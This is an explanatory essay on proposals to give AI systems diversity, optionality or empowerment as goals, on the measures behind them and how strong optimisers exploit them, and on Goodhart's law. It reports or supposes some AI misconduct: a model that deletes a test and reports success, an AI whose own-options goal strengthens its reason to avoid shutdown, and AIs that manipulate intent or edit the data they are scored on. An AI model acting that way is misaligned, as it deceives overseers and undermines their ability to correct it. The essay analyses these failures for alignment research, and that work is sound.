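# Diversity and optionality as goals for AI, and how strong optimisers exploit them

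## Why would anyone give an AI a goal such as diversity or optionality?

Some researchers, and the head of at least one large AI company, have proposed diversity and optionality as goals for very capable AI systems. Diversity is how many different kinds of thing there are, and how different they are, by some stated measure. Optionality is how many meaningfully different futures an agent could still bring about. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, firm, robot or program. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI, defines optionality by goals instead of futures, so an agent has more of it the more goals it could still reach from its current situation. Someone with savings, good health and a passport has more optionality than someone in prison, whatever either of them hopes to do next.

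The proposals belong to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people want. Most alignment methods are meant to give the system more information about what people want, through instructions, ratings or written principles. The proposals for diversity and optionality deliberately leave most of that information out. They give the AI a target that should suit nearly everyone and leave people to fill in the rest themselves. Such a target may not stay safe once a system far better at searching than its designers starts to maximise it.

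### Proxies and pressure

The manager of a call centre wants customers' problems solved. She cannot listen to ten thousand calls a day, so she pays her staff a bonus for each call they close. Solved problems are her true goal. A true goal is what the designers of a system or the people it affects actually want, whether or not anyone can write it down. The count of closed calls is a proxy objective, the measurable quantity that a system pursues in place of the true goal. The bonus is the reward. An employee who looks for ways to close more calls is acting as an optimiser, a system that searches for the actions or outcomes that score highest on some objective.

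How well the scheme works depends on how hard the staff search for ways to raise the count. An employee who makes a modest effort will type faster and chat less, which benefits customers. One who considers every possible way will notice that hanging up closes a call in two seconds, and that the angry customer then rings back, adding another call to close. Optimisation pressure is how hard a system searches for high scores, for example how many alternatives it compares or how far it departs from ordinary behaviour. The count was a fair guide to solved problems until the staff had a reason to raise the count itself. The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. It says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people make it a target.

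In machine learning, the reward is a number, and training makes behaviour that preceded a high number more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the proxy objective but fails the true goal. In a February 2026 interview with Elon Musk, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the example of a model rewarded for solving a programming problem, which can delete the test and report that it solved the problem. Developers can still catch this. Patel was more worried about later systems doing work that people have no good way to verify, such as designing a rocket engine.

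### The trouble with writing values down

The manager's natural response is to fix the measure. She can withhold the bonus when a customer rings back within a week, but staff then benefit from making it difficult to ring back. A call centre can go wrong in only so many ways, and after a few rounds of fixes she may arrive at something tolerable. For an AI with wide influence over people's lives, the list of things to protect would have to cover most of what anyone cares about, much of which nobody has ever put into words. In a milder form of this complaint, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv objected in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) that designers have to invent and adjust a new utility function (a formula that scores outcomes) for every new case. They looked for one that would serve almost any agent with sensors and moving parts.

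Designers could instead have the AI learn values from people, but Heitzig and Potham (2025) give a reason to avoid this too in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. An AI that learns what people value has to understand what situations mean to them, whereas an AI that measures people's power mostly needs to know which actions lead to which states, and with what probability. For example, it would need to know that a door opens onto a street, but not why anyone wants to go out.

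People disagree about religion, animals, and how much risk to take for how much wealth. Even a complete list of values would therefore reflect only some people's views, and an AI that maximised it would override everyone else's. *Optimizing for Agency?*, a forum post from February 2024, gives the example of one person who wants a house built in a field and another who wants the field to stay as it is. An AI with a theory of the good life would decide in favour of one of them. The AI imagined in the post would try to preserve the agency of both, which would push them to negotiate and perhaps choose another site for the house. This mostly postpones the disagreement, since the AI must still weigh one person's options against the other's.

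Another reason is that moral views change. An AI built in 1700 with the majority opinions of its day on slavery, and the power to entrench them, would have been a catastrophe that most of its builders could not have recognised. Present-day opinions presumably contain errors too. In the LessWrong essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) expects the human values that have least to do with gaining power to be the most likely to drift as people and their culture change. He therefore thinks that writing those values into an AI wrongly, or locking them in, could be disastrous.

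Letting the AI update as people's values change does not solve the problem, because the AI can cause the change. A system scored on satisfied wishes can raise its score by influencing people to want things that are easier to provide. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) concludes that a full solution to the problems of changing preferences may not exist, and that designers will have to balance risks against capabilities.

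A goal of keeping options open removes much of the human judgement that would otherwise go into the system, and for the people who propose such goals, that is most of the attraction. It seems that nobody has to write the list or choose one person's list over another's, and that later generations can change their minds. But someone still has to decide which differences make futures "meaningfully different", and two people may disagree about that as sharply as about the field.

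### The proposals

Cannell's proposal is the most developed of the early ones. It centres on empowerment, a formal measure of optionality defined as the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about the states that follow. He proposes that a powerful AI should maximise the empowerment of humans and need not learn a detailed model of what they value. He argues that knowledge, health, wealth and influence help with nearly any long-term aim, so an AI can supply them without knowing which aim a person has. Cannell came to the idea independently, then found that Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques had already built and tested a small version in 2021, with artificial agents in simple simulated worlds.

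Musk's proposal is the best known and the least worked out. When he launched his company xAI in July 2023, he said it would aim for a "maximally curious" AI. TechCentral contrasted this with explicitly programming morality into the system. Musk argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because humanity is interesting. In remarks that Fortune (2023) printed, he guessed that the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids together are less interesting than human beings.

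When Patel pressed him in February 2026, Musk turned this into something closer to a claim about diversity. He said that scope matters as well as scale, and that wiping out humanity would only slightly increase the number of near-identical robots, while losing all the information humanity holds and the chance to see how it develops. Patel doubted that humans would remain the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the same atoms. Musk called the outcome a matter of probabilities and argued that trying is better than not trying.

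Musk has also praised optionality as a goal. In an interview broadcast on 1 December 2026, which appeared in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he recalled an idea proposed years earlier at an AI safety meeting in Puerto Rico. The AI would maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, leaving people free to do what they want so long as they do not infringe on others. He called it a good idea. He does not seem to have given up curiosity as a goal, because he still put truth-seeking and curiosity first among the principles for alignment in an October interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, also translated by 虎嗅网 (2026). The two goals could conflict, since an AI could find people interesting and still confine them, as a zoo confines animals. Musk has not said how he would combine them.

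By November 2023, discussion on LessWrong had widened from human power to optionality in general. Contributors suggested maximising the number of meaningfully different choices open to humans and other beings, partly because they thought that choices were easier to define than happiness and that a small mistake in defining happiness could be ruinous. Another suggestion that month was to maximise the diversity of states in the universe over the longest possible time.

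*Optimizing for Agency?* followed in February 2024. It starts from the premise that a superintelligence optimising for almost any target would kill people, even if the target were as benign as curing cancer. It proposes agency as a possible exception. The AI would do whatever each person asks and stop anyone from reducing the agency of others, and developers might train it on simulated people before letting it near real ones. By the post's own account, fish would become more or less immortal, and everyone might end up living in a simulation, where the AI has finer control. People might be unable to die or to sleep, because a sleeping person has less agency than a waking one, though the post expresses the hope that they could opt out, since a ban on sleep also reduces agency. These outcomes don't require a malicious AI or a bug. They result from pursuing the stated goal literally, just as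 hanging up on callers results from literally maximising the number of closed calls.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2024) make a narrower version of this case in *Intent-Aligned AI Systems Must Optimize for Agency Preservation*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They argue that it is not enough for an AI to tell the truth and do what its users intend, because human intent can be manipulated. A system can change what people intend and then do what they now intend, and at each step they will judge that it did as they wished. They therefore propose long-term human agency as a separate standard, which designers may have to optimise for explicitly. They offer a formal definition based on forward-looking evaluation, which means judging an interaction by the control it leaves people with later.

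These texts are arguments of differing weight. Musk's is a line of thought from interviews, the forum posts are, by their writers' account, sketches, and the ICML paper defends a position. The experiments come from a smaller technical literature. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), for instance, trains assistants to widen the range of future states a human user can reach and to give the user's actions more influence over which state occurs.

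### Whose options, and as a goal or a limit

Giving an AI a goal of optionality can mean three things, with different risks. An AI that runs a town's water supply can serve as an example.

An AI could be given the goal of maximising its own options. It would then gain by acquiring more pumps, money and computers and a spare copy of itself, and the residents would matter to it only if they increased or reduced its options. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed this kind of goal, which they called empowerment, as a general-purpose drive for artificial agents. It may be harmless in a small robot, but in a very capable system it comes close to what alignment researchers fear most. *The Veto Variable* points out that an agent with any unfinished goal already has a reason to avoid shutdown, since shutdown would stop it from achieving the goal. Making its own options the final goal would strengthen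 that reason. An AI that maximises interest or diversity raises a similar concern. It need not want power for its own sake, but it scores the world by its own measure, and people are only part of what it measures.

The AI's goal could instead be the residents' options. This is the goal in Cannell's proposal, in the freedom-of-action idea that Musk praised and in most of the forum proposals. Cannell describes the selfish and the altruistic AI as nearly the same machine. Both predict possible futures and estimate how much power an agent would have in each, and they differ in whether that agent is the AI or somebody else. The altruistic water manager repairs pipes and builds reserves. It might also refuse to let the town drain a reservoir even when the town has a good reason to, because a full reservoir leaves the residents more options than an empty one.

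An AI could instead have an ordinary goal, such as supplying cheap and clean water, with preserving options as a limit on how it pursues that goal. Researchers call this kind of limit an impact measure. It penalises the AI for changing what can still be reached or achieved, compared with a baseline such as the AI doing nothing. An AI managing the water supply would then avoid a plan that permanently dries out a wetland, even if the plan saved money, but it would have no reason to create options for anyone.

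Proposals do not always separate limits from goals. Mitelut and colleagues write of preserving agency, which sounds like a limit, and of optimising for it, which sounds like a goal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) openly draws on several traditions. Its interest in preserving options comes from research on impact measures, its structural measure from work on empowerment, and its way of adding up many people's power from social choice theory, which studies how to combine individuals' interests into one decision. The distinction still matters for safety, because the goal of maximising people's options gives a system a reason to keep reshaping the world in search of more, whereas a limit does not.

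### Harder to exploit, or harder to check

The argument for a broad goal is roughly that it leaves out less of what people care about. The count of closed calls went wrong because it left out almost everything the manager cared about, and her staff could sacrifice all of that without losing any of their bonus. An AI with a broad goal would lose score for ruining people's health, poisoning their water or taking their money, even if nobody had thought to list those harms, because each one reduces what people can do. Cannell goes further and argues that human empowerment is, by construction, the proxy that good long-term plans converge on for almost any set of values. That would make it about as resistant to Goodhart's law as a proxy can be.

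The doubt is whether a number can capture a goal as broad as "keep people's options open". An AI can only maximise a number, and to get one somebody has to decide which states count as different, how far ahead to look and what people could really bring themselves to do. Each choice leaves something out, which can open a gap between the number and the goal. *Optimizing for Agency?* shows how easily this can happen with its example of sleepless citizens, which its author found without running any search.

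A broad goal is also harder to check than the call centre's. The manager can ring fifty customers and ask whether their problems went away. An inspector checking whether an AI has given a population more options has to compare possible futures, nearly all of which will never happen, and the best available estimate of them may come from the AI's own model of the world. When Musk told Patel that reality is the best verifier because nobody can fool physics, Patel answered that a system could still fool people's ability to tell what it had done with reality. That would be easier with a count of unused possibilities than with a rocket engine, because people can at least see whether an engine fires. It is therefore unclear whether breadth makes a proxy harder to exploit or only harder to check.

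## How are diversity and optionality measured, and what can each measure be made to count?

Economists, ecologists and robotics researchers have proposed several measures of diversity or optionality, mostly to describe situations in which nobody was trying to raise them. To judge such a measure as a goal for an AI, it helps to look for the easiest way to raise it without adding anything people value, because a strong optimiser would find the same method.

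### Counting options

The simplest measure of optionality is the number of options a person has. It sounds crude, but it follows from assumptions that are hard to reject one at a time. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) wanted to rank sets of options by how much freedom of choice they offer. They assumed three axioms:

1. Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, since neither leaves anything to choose.
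2. Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms ranks sets by the number of options they contain. Suppose one café offers tea or coffee and another offers milk or juice. By the first axiom, tea alone and milk alone offer equal freedom. By the third, they remain equal when coffee is added to both, so tea or coffee offers the same freedom as milk or coffee. Coffee alone and juice alone are also equal, and adding milk to both shows that milk or coffee offers the same freedom as milk or juice. The two cafés therefore offer equal freedom, and the same argument works for any two pairs of drinks. Adding a third drink always increases freedom. By the second axiom, tea or coffee offers more freedom than tea alone, so adding juice to both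 shows that all three drinks offer more than tea or juice, and therefore more than any other pair. The same steps work for longer menus. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this rule naive.

The measure goes wrong when options are near-duplicates. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer retell a 1960 example by the economist Gérard Debreu, with a yellow bus, a red bus and a train. Offered any two of these, a traveller may be equally likely to take either. Offered all three, she takes the train more often than either bus, because to her the buses are nearly the same option. The third axiom does not account for this similarity. The red bus alone and the train alone offer equal freedom, so the axiom requires them to remain equal when a yellow bus is added to each, even though the train and the yellow bus give a choice of how to travel and the two buses give only a choice of colour.

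An AI that maximised the number of options would choose a new paint colour over a new railway, because each counts as one option and the paint costs less. If it ran a town's water supply, it could split the standard tariff into 400 tariffs that differ by a penny. Every resident would then have 400 options, but would have to read through a long list of nearly identical tariffs.

One fix is to count groups of similar options, so that the two buses count once. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a measure of this kind. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, Van Hees objects that degrees of difference matter too. A blue train is more like a red bus than like a glass of red wine, and a measure that only sorts pairs into "similar" and "not similar" cannot capture such degrees.

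### Entropy and noise

A count also ignores how common each thing is. A forest of 990 pines and ten oaks has two species, and so does a forest with 500 of each. Shannon entropy, a measure of unpredictability from information theory, distinguishes them:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, or the share of trees that belong to species i. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a draw from 1,024 equally likely outcomes has 10 bits. Ecologists often raise 2 to the power of H to get an effective number of species. The result is 2 for the evenly mixed forest and about 1.06 for the forest of pines.

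Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, as in random noise. A black-and-white screen of a million pixels, each set by a coin toss, has an entropy of a million bits. Any collection of real photographs shown on that screen would have less, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to match. An AI told to maximise the entropy of the world's states would do best by scrambling them. Agents trained to seek novelty have stopped in front of screens of random images for a related reason.

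Because the formula uses shares and not totals, the optimiser can also raise the effective number of species cheaply by removing trees. Planting 980 oaks in the forest of pines would raise the number to 2, the most that two species can give, but felling 980 pines would do the same for less money.

### Correcting for similarity

By either of these measures, six species of barnacle are as diverse as six species with almost nothing in common. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, published in 2012, correct this by asking the user for one more input. For every pair of species, the user supplies a similarity Z between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). The next step is to work out how ordinary each species is, meaning how similar one of its members is, on average, to a randomly chosen member of the whole community. In the simplest version, diversity is 1 divided by the average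 ordinariness:

D = 1 / Σᵢⱼ pᵢ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

The full family of measures has a parameter q, which changes the kind of average and so the weight that rare species receive. With (Zp)ᵢ for the ordinariness of species i, the general formula is:

D = (Σᵢ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

If no two species have anything in common, the formula gives the number of species when q = 0 and approaches the effective number of species from Shannon entropy as q approaches 1.

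If ten equally common items each have a similarity of 0.99 to every other, a random draw returns any given item one time in ten, with similarity 1, and a different item nine times in ten, with similarity 0.99. The ordinariness of each item is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.991, and the diversity is 1/0.991, or about 1.01, compared with a plain count of 10. The diversity is the same for every value of q because all ten items are equally ordinary. Under this measure, repainting buses adds almost no diversity, and adding a perfect copy adds none.

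Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted the idea to machine learning. They put the similarities in a table, divide every entry by the number of items and compute the table's eigenvalues, which describe how many independent ways the items vary. The eigenvalues add up to 1, like probabilities, so they have an entropy, and the score is the effective number calculated from that entropy. For the ten near-duplicates, one eigenvalue is 0.991 and the other nine are 0.001 each, so the score is about 1.07. Besides datasets, researchers already apply the score to AI agents, such as those in *VendiRL* (2025) that learn a range of skills without an outside reward.

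An optimiser can also raise its score by finding items that the similarity function rates as different but people see as alike. Friedman and Dieng leave the choice of function to the user. For text, one common choice is the overlap in short sequences of words. An AI could then write one story ten times, swapping in synonyms until no two versions shared a phrase, and score close to 10. For images, designers often use a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then compare the lists. Changes too small for anyone to see can alter those numbers greatly.

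Noise can inflate this score too. Two screens of random static agree on about half their pixels by chance, so a similarity function based on the correlation between pixels gives them a similarity near zero. A thousand such screens therefore count as nearly a thousand different things. Friedman and Dieng recommend using their score alongside a separate measure of quality. This is sensible for testing an image generator, but someone who chose diversity as a goal to avoid defining quality would have to define it after all.

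### Empowerment

A world can be full of variety that nobody in it controls. Optionality needs a link between what a person does and what happens next, and Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, a 2005 paper, measure that link directly. They treat the path from an agent's actions to its later perceptions as a communication channel, like a telephone line, and compute the most information the agent could send along it:

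E = max over p(a) of I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is a sequence of n actions, and S is what the agent's sensors register at the end of it. H(S) is the uncertainty about S when the actions are unknown, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains when they are known. The difference, called mutual information, is how much one learns about S by knowing the actions. The maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences, and its value is called the channel capacity. The capacity is zero if nothing the agent does affects what it perceives.

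Pure noise does not raise empowerment. Suppose someone presses keys on a keypad that is disconnected from its screen, while the screen shows one of 1,024 patterns at random. The screen's entropy is 10 bits. Knowing which keys the person pressed still leaves 10 bits of uncertainty, so empowerment is 10 − 10 = 0.

If the cable is reconnected, each code brings up its own pattern. Knowing the code then removes all uncertainty about the pattern, so empowerment rises to 10 bits, even if the patterns mean nothing to anyone. A person who can reliably enter any one of four careers has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The person at the keypad has five times as much empowerment by this measure, so an AI could raise someone's score by closing off three of the four careers and installing a keypad.

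An AI could also raise a person's channel capacity without closing any options. When choices are independent, their bits add up, so a new keypad adds 10 bits to whatever the person already has. Going from four possible careers to eight adds 1 bit, and so does a switch for a lamp that nobody needs. Doubling someone's career options might take years of schooling and a change in the economy, while the lamp costs a few pounds. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* objects more generally that channel capacity has no clear link to attaining goals, and proposes a measure based on goals instead.

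An agent's empowerment also depends on how many steps ahead are counted. *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), describes an agent in a ten-by-ten maze. Over five steps, its empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits depending on where it starts, which means it can reach between about 11 and 46 squares. Over one step, an agent in a small cell can score as well as one in an open field if the walls are more than one step away. Over a hundred steps, the maze agent can reach every square from every other, so all positions score the same and the measure gives no reason to prefer one.

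### Options nobody can find

The maximum in the formula covers every sequence of actions, including those that no one would ever think of. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell points out that some fairly short strings of characters would give a person control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency if they sent them over the internet now. Nobody can work out what those strings are, but channel capacity still counts the money as within reach. An AI could raise people's measured empowerment in the same way, by putting new options behind passwords that it never tells anyone.

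Effective empowerment avoids this by dropping the maximum. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define it as

E(s) = I(A; S_H | S₀ = s)

which is the information that an agent's actions carry about the state H steps after a starting state s, given how everyone involved, including the AI assistant, actually behaves. Passwords that nobody types contribute nothing.

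Effective empowerment depends on how predictable people are. A student who is certain to become a nurse has zero effective empowerment over her career, even if three other careers are open to her, because an observer learns nothing from her choice. If she picked one of the four at random, she would have 2 bits. An AI could therefore raise the score by making people less predictable, without giving them any new options.

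### Mirrors and echoes

Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment only over what the agent perceives, and gave an example of an odd result. An animal that lives in total darkness has no use for eyes, and losing them would not reduce its empowerment. But if it can produce a flash of light that it sees, its empowerment is higher if it keeps both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful.

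Cannell describes the same weakness in other settings. In a world made of text, an agent could get close to the maximum score with an echo command, which prints back whatever the agent types. A message of 100 letters can take 26¹⁰⁰ forms, so the echo is worth about 470 bits, against 2 bits for the choice of four careers. In a three-dimensional world, a mirror similarly shows a person's movements back to her, so an AI that maximised her empowerment in this form would have good reason to surround her with mirrors.

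Cannell's remedy is to measure the information that actions carry about the state of the world instead of about the agent's observations. He expects this to avoid most of the problem, because an agent perceives only a small part of the world's state at any moment. The change does remove the special advantage of showing things to someone. But the letters of an echoed message in a computer's memory and the patterns on the keypad's screen are also part of the world, so the keypad still scores 10 bits unless somebody leaves them out of the description of the state.

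A complete record of an agent's actions can inflate its empowerment score. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that can sense every action it has ever taken. Each sequence of actions then leads to a different perception, so the agent's empowerment is the same everywhere, and as high as its repertoire of actions allows. A log file would have the same effect on a measure based on states. If an AI installed software to record a prisoner's every movement, the prisoner's score would rise to its maximum, and opening the cell door would not raise it further.

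### Counting reachable states

Channel capacity is slow to compute. An agent with five possible moves has nearly ten million sequences of ten moves, and each further move multiplies that number by five. The calculation is quicker when every action has one certain result, because H(S | A) is then zero and empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques used counts of this kind for the artificial assistants they tested in 2021. Yang and colleagues note that such a count is simpler because it depends on an agent's states and not on its actions.

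A count of reachable states is also easier to inflate than empowerment when actions have uncertain results, because it includes outcomes that come from noise. A bus that drives to one of 100 stops at random makes all 100 reachable, although its passengers have no control over where they end up and therefore no empowerment.

Yang and colleagues raise a more worrying case, in which a state remains accessible but other agents, not the person concerned, determine whether it comes about. An AI that took over all of someone's decisions could keep every outcome possible, leaving the count of accessible states unchanged. Empowerment would fall, because the person's own actions would no longer affect the outcome.

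Near-duplicates are a problem here too. Without noise, two neighbouring squares add as much to the count as two squares at opposite ends of the maze. Salge and colleagues describe a small amount of noise as useful because it blurs neighbouring squares together, so that action sequences that end far apart contribute more.

### Which differences matter

Each of these repairs requires somebody to decide which differences matter. Similarity-sensitive diversity needs a table of similarities, and empowerment needs a horizon and a list of the variables that make up the state. These decisions can reverse the result. Leinster and Cobbold compared butterflies in the canopy of an Ecuadorian rainforest with those in the understorey below. When they treated all species as equally different, the canopy was at least as diverse at every value of q. When they gave species of the same genus a similarity of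 0.5, a figure they call arbitrary, the understorey was more diverse for most values of q. The choice of q matters as well. A Caribbean reef had three fewer coral species in 2005 than in 1996, so its diversity had fallen by a plain species count. But its coral species had become more equal in abundance, and for q of 1 or more its diversity had risen by two to three effective species.

Leinster and Cobbold answer the complaint that this makes their measure too subjective by saying that "diversity is subjective". That is a good answer for an ecologist, who can publish both results and explain why they differ, but an AI that acts on a single number needs a decision in advance about how to calculate it.

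Such decisions are value judgements, at least where people's options are concerned. Four careers matter more than 1,024 patterns on a screen because people's lives go differently depending on the career, and a measure of physical differences alone would not capture that. The economist Amartya Sen objected to measuring freedom by counting options. In his view, three options that a person considers bad, awful and gruesome do not give her as much freedom as three that she considers good, excellent and superb.

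A natural compromise is to count only options that some reasonable person might want, but this leads to a contradiction that Peter Jones and Robert Sugden discovered. Suppose every reasonable person prefers a good meal to a beating. Adding the meal to a set that contains only the beating should increase freedom, but adding the beating to a set that contains only the meal should not. Both additions produce the same set, so the meal alone must offer more freedom than the beating alone. Yet under the first of Pattanaik and Xu's axioms, any two sets with one option each offer equal freedom. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* uses a variation of this theorem to argue that freedom of choice has no value of its own. A designer could instead give up only the axiom, but then the measure would no longer be neutral about what the options are.

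Defenders of neutral measures can reply that Sen confuses how much freedom someone has with how much good it does her. Most people do seem to separate the two. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare menus of hospitals from which a patient could choose. A large majority ranked the menus by size when judging freedom of choice, but they more often went by the quality of the hospitals when judging which menu was better overall. More than 80% also preferred, at least once, a menu that they thought offered more freedom even though it did not contain a better hospital.

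The distinction between the amount of freedom and its worth is sound, but it offers little protection against an optimiser. Every option in the survey was a hospital, so even the longest list contained nothing as useless as the keypad. An AI that maximises the amount of freedom and ignores its worth has no reason to leave useless options off the list.

A better defence is Heitzig and Potham's point that an AI can measure people's power with little understanding of what things mean to them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* adds that a list of the freedoms that matter most is hard to compile. A mistake about what things mean to people could also be harder to notice than a room full of useless switches. Designers might therefore reasonably prefer a neutral measure whose loopholes they can work out on paper. They would still have to close those loopholes before a strong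 optimiser used them, and closing the keypad loophole means telling the AI, in some form, that careers matter more than patterns on a screen.

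## Why does strong optimisation pull a proxy away from what it stands for?

Anyone can find loopholes like the keypad, the mirror and the extra paint colours by studying a formula for an afternoon. Designers could then patch the formula, but the better proxy would still have loopholes that nobody has noticed yet. Researchers who study Goodhart's law have tried to work out what a strong optimiser does to such a proxy, and how much a proxy must include before it is safe to maximise.

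### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together, and goals of diversity or optionality are vulnerable to all four.

Regressional failure can occur even when a measurement's only flaw is random error. Suppose an AI estimates how many real options each of a thousand plans would give a town, and each estimate is randomly somewhat too high or too low. The plan with the highest estimate is probably good, but its estimate is probably also too high, so the town should expect fewer options than estimated. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

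Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes the world into conditions where the proxy and the goal are no longer correlated. Suppose a survey covers towns with up to ten employers, and finds that each extra employer makes residents better off by about one unit. Comparing employers also takes effort, so the true benefit of n employers is n − n²/1000. With ten employers the effort subtracts only 0.1 units from 10, which no survey would detect. The benefit peaks at 500 employers, falls to zero at 1,000 and reaches −2,000 at 2,000. A planner who fitted a straight line to the survey would keep adding employers past all these points. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which a different process takes over. For example, people with a lot of empowerment in ordinary towns tend to have health, savings and education. In a town whose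 residents had a million bits each, most of the bits would come from something like keypads, because nothing else supplies them so easily. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

In causal failure, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but the optimiser raises the proxy in a way that bypasses the cause of the correlation. Cities with many cuisines tend to have free residents, partly because wealth and open borders bring both. An AI that subsidised a hundred kinds of restaurant in a police state would increase the number of cuisines without making residents freer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If long answers are better only because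 informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. In the crudest version, the optimiser changes the measurement itself. For example, an AI in charge of biodiversity could edit the database of species sightings.

Adversarial failure involves another party with its own goals. If a government paid landowners for each plant species on their land, a landowner could buy one potted plant from each of 300 foreign species, and any that escaped might crowd out native ones. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to the story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones. The other party could also be the AI itself. If people judged it by a measure of their options while it wanted something else, it could learn what the measure counts and supply exactly that.

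### How much of a gain is real

The regressional case has an exact solution if the error is well behaved. Let M be a plan's proxy score, G its true value and ξ the error:

M = G + ξ

Suppose that the value G and the error ξ are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and the same variance. Because their distributions are identical, each accounts on average for half of any given score M, so the expected value of a plan that scores m is m/2.

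If value and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 1,000 plans scores about 4.6 on average but is worth about 2.3. The best of a million plans scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. Half of the score is error in both cases, but the larger search still finds a better plan.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a more general formula for normal distributions. Among plans that score above a high threshold m, the expected value is approximately

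m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. With equal variances and no covariance the formula gives one half again. If value varies three times as much as the error, three quarters of the gain is real. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this situation benign. Among the very top scorers the score becomes a poor guide to which plan is better, but the value keeps rising as the threshold rises.

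*Embedded Agency* calls regressional failure the easiest kind to beat and advises "just use Bayes!" In this example, that means halving every score to get a realistic estimate. The order of the scores stays the same, so the AI would pick the same plan but expect less from it. The correction changes the choice only when some estimates are noisier than others. For instance, a plan whose benefits lie fifty years away would lose more of its score and drop down the list.

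### When large errors are common

Normally distributed errors do little harm because large ones are very rare. The chance of an error more than ten standard deviations above the mean is less than one in 10²³. Extreme values are much more common in heavy-tailed distributions. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², for example, one plan in a hundred has an error above 10, and one in ten thousand has an error above 100.

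Suppose the errors follow this second pattern while true values still follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An AI searches a million plans and finds one that scores 1,000. A true value near 1,000 is practically impossible, but an error of that size occurs about once in a million plans. The score is therefore almost entirely error, and the plan's expected true value is the same as that of a plan picked at random. A moderately selective AI would have done better, because a moderately high score still partly reflects true value.

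El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results of this kind for several distributions. When the true value lies between 0 and 1 and errors are exponential, which is less extreme than the power law above, they find that the expected value plateaus. Each further unit of error is as unlikely as the one before, so once scores exceed 1, a higher score means more error and the same expected value. Further selection then neither helps nor harms. With power-law errors, the correlation between score and value among the top scorers turns negative, so further selection lowers the expected value.

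They also estimate how selective one can safely be when errors have thick tails. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, which is very high by the standards of social science, choosing more narrowly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 per cent, and picking the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. By the same rule, an AI that picks the highest-scoring of a million plans would need a proxy whose correlation with the goal is within about half a trillionth of 1.

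Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply these results to general-purpose AI. They argue that harmful selection is a plausible default, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that a proxy leaves unconstrained. They add that nobody can tell in advance at what point the proxy will fail, because measuring the tail of the error requires the true goal in mathematical form, and anyone who had that would not need a proxy. This second argument is hard to answer, but the first is weaker, because the theorems cover particular families of distributions and nobody knows which family describes a real AI's objective.

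There is weak evidence that simple measures of optionality have heavy-tailed errors. An echo command scores over 200 times as much empowerment as a choice between four careers. Few plans for a town would include such a command, but those that did would fill the top of any ranking by empowerment. Heavy-tailed errors behave this way, although two examples are too few to establish the shape of the tail.

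In all of these calculations the size of the error is independent of the plan's value, so the worst result of too much selection is a plan of average value. Outcomes can be much worse if bad plans tend to have large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the expected value can then fall without limit, even if the error averages zero at every level of value. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example where it falls towards the lowest possible value. In one version, doubling the threshold score cuts the expected value to about a quarter. Lighter tails make the fall faster in their example, the reverse of the usual pattern, so designers could not rely on light tails alone.

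### Why large errors might go with bad plans

Keypads cost money and take up space that a town could use for schools. If resources are limited, an AI can raise its score by taking resources from whatever the score leaves out, so the plans with the most inflated scores also take the most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem to this effect in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

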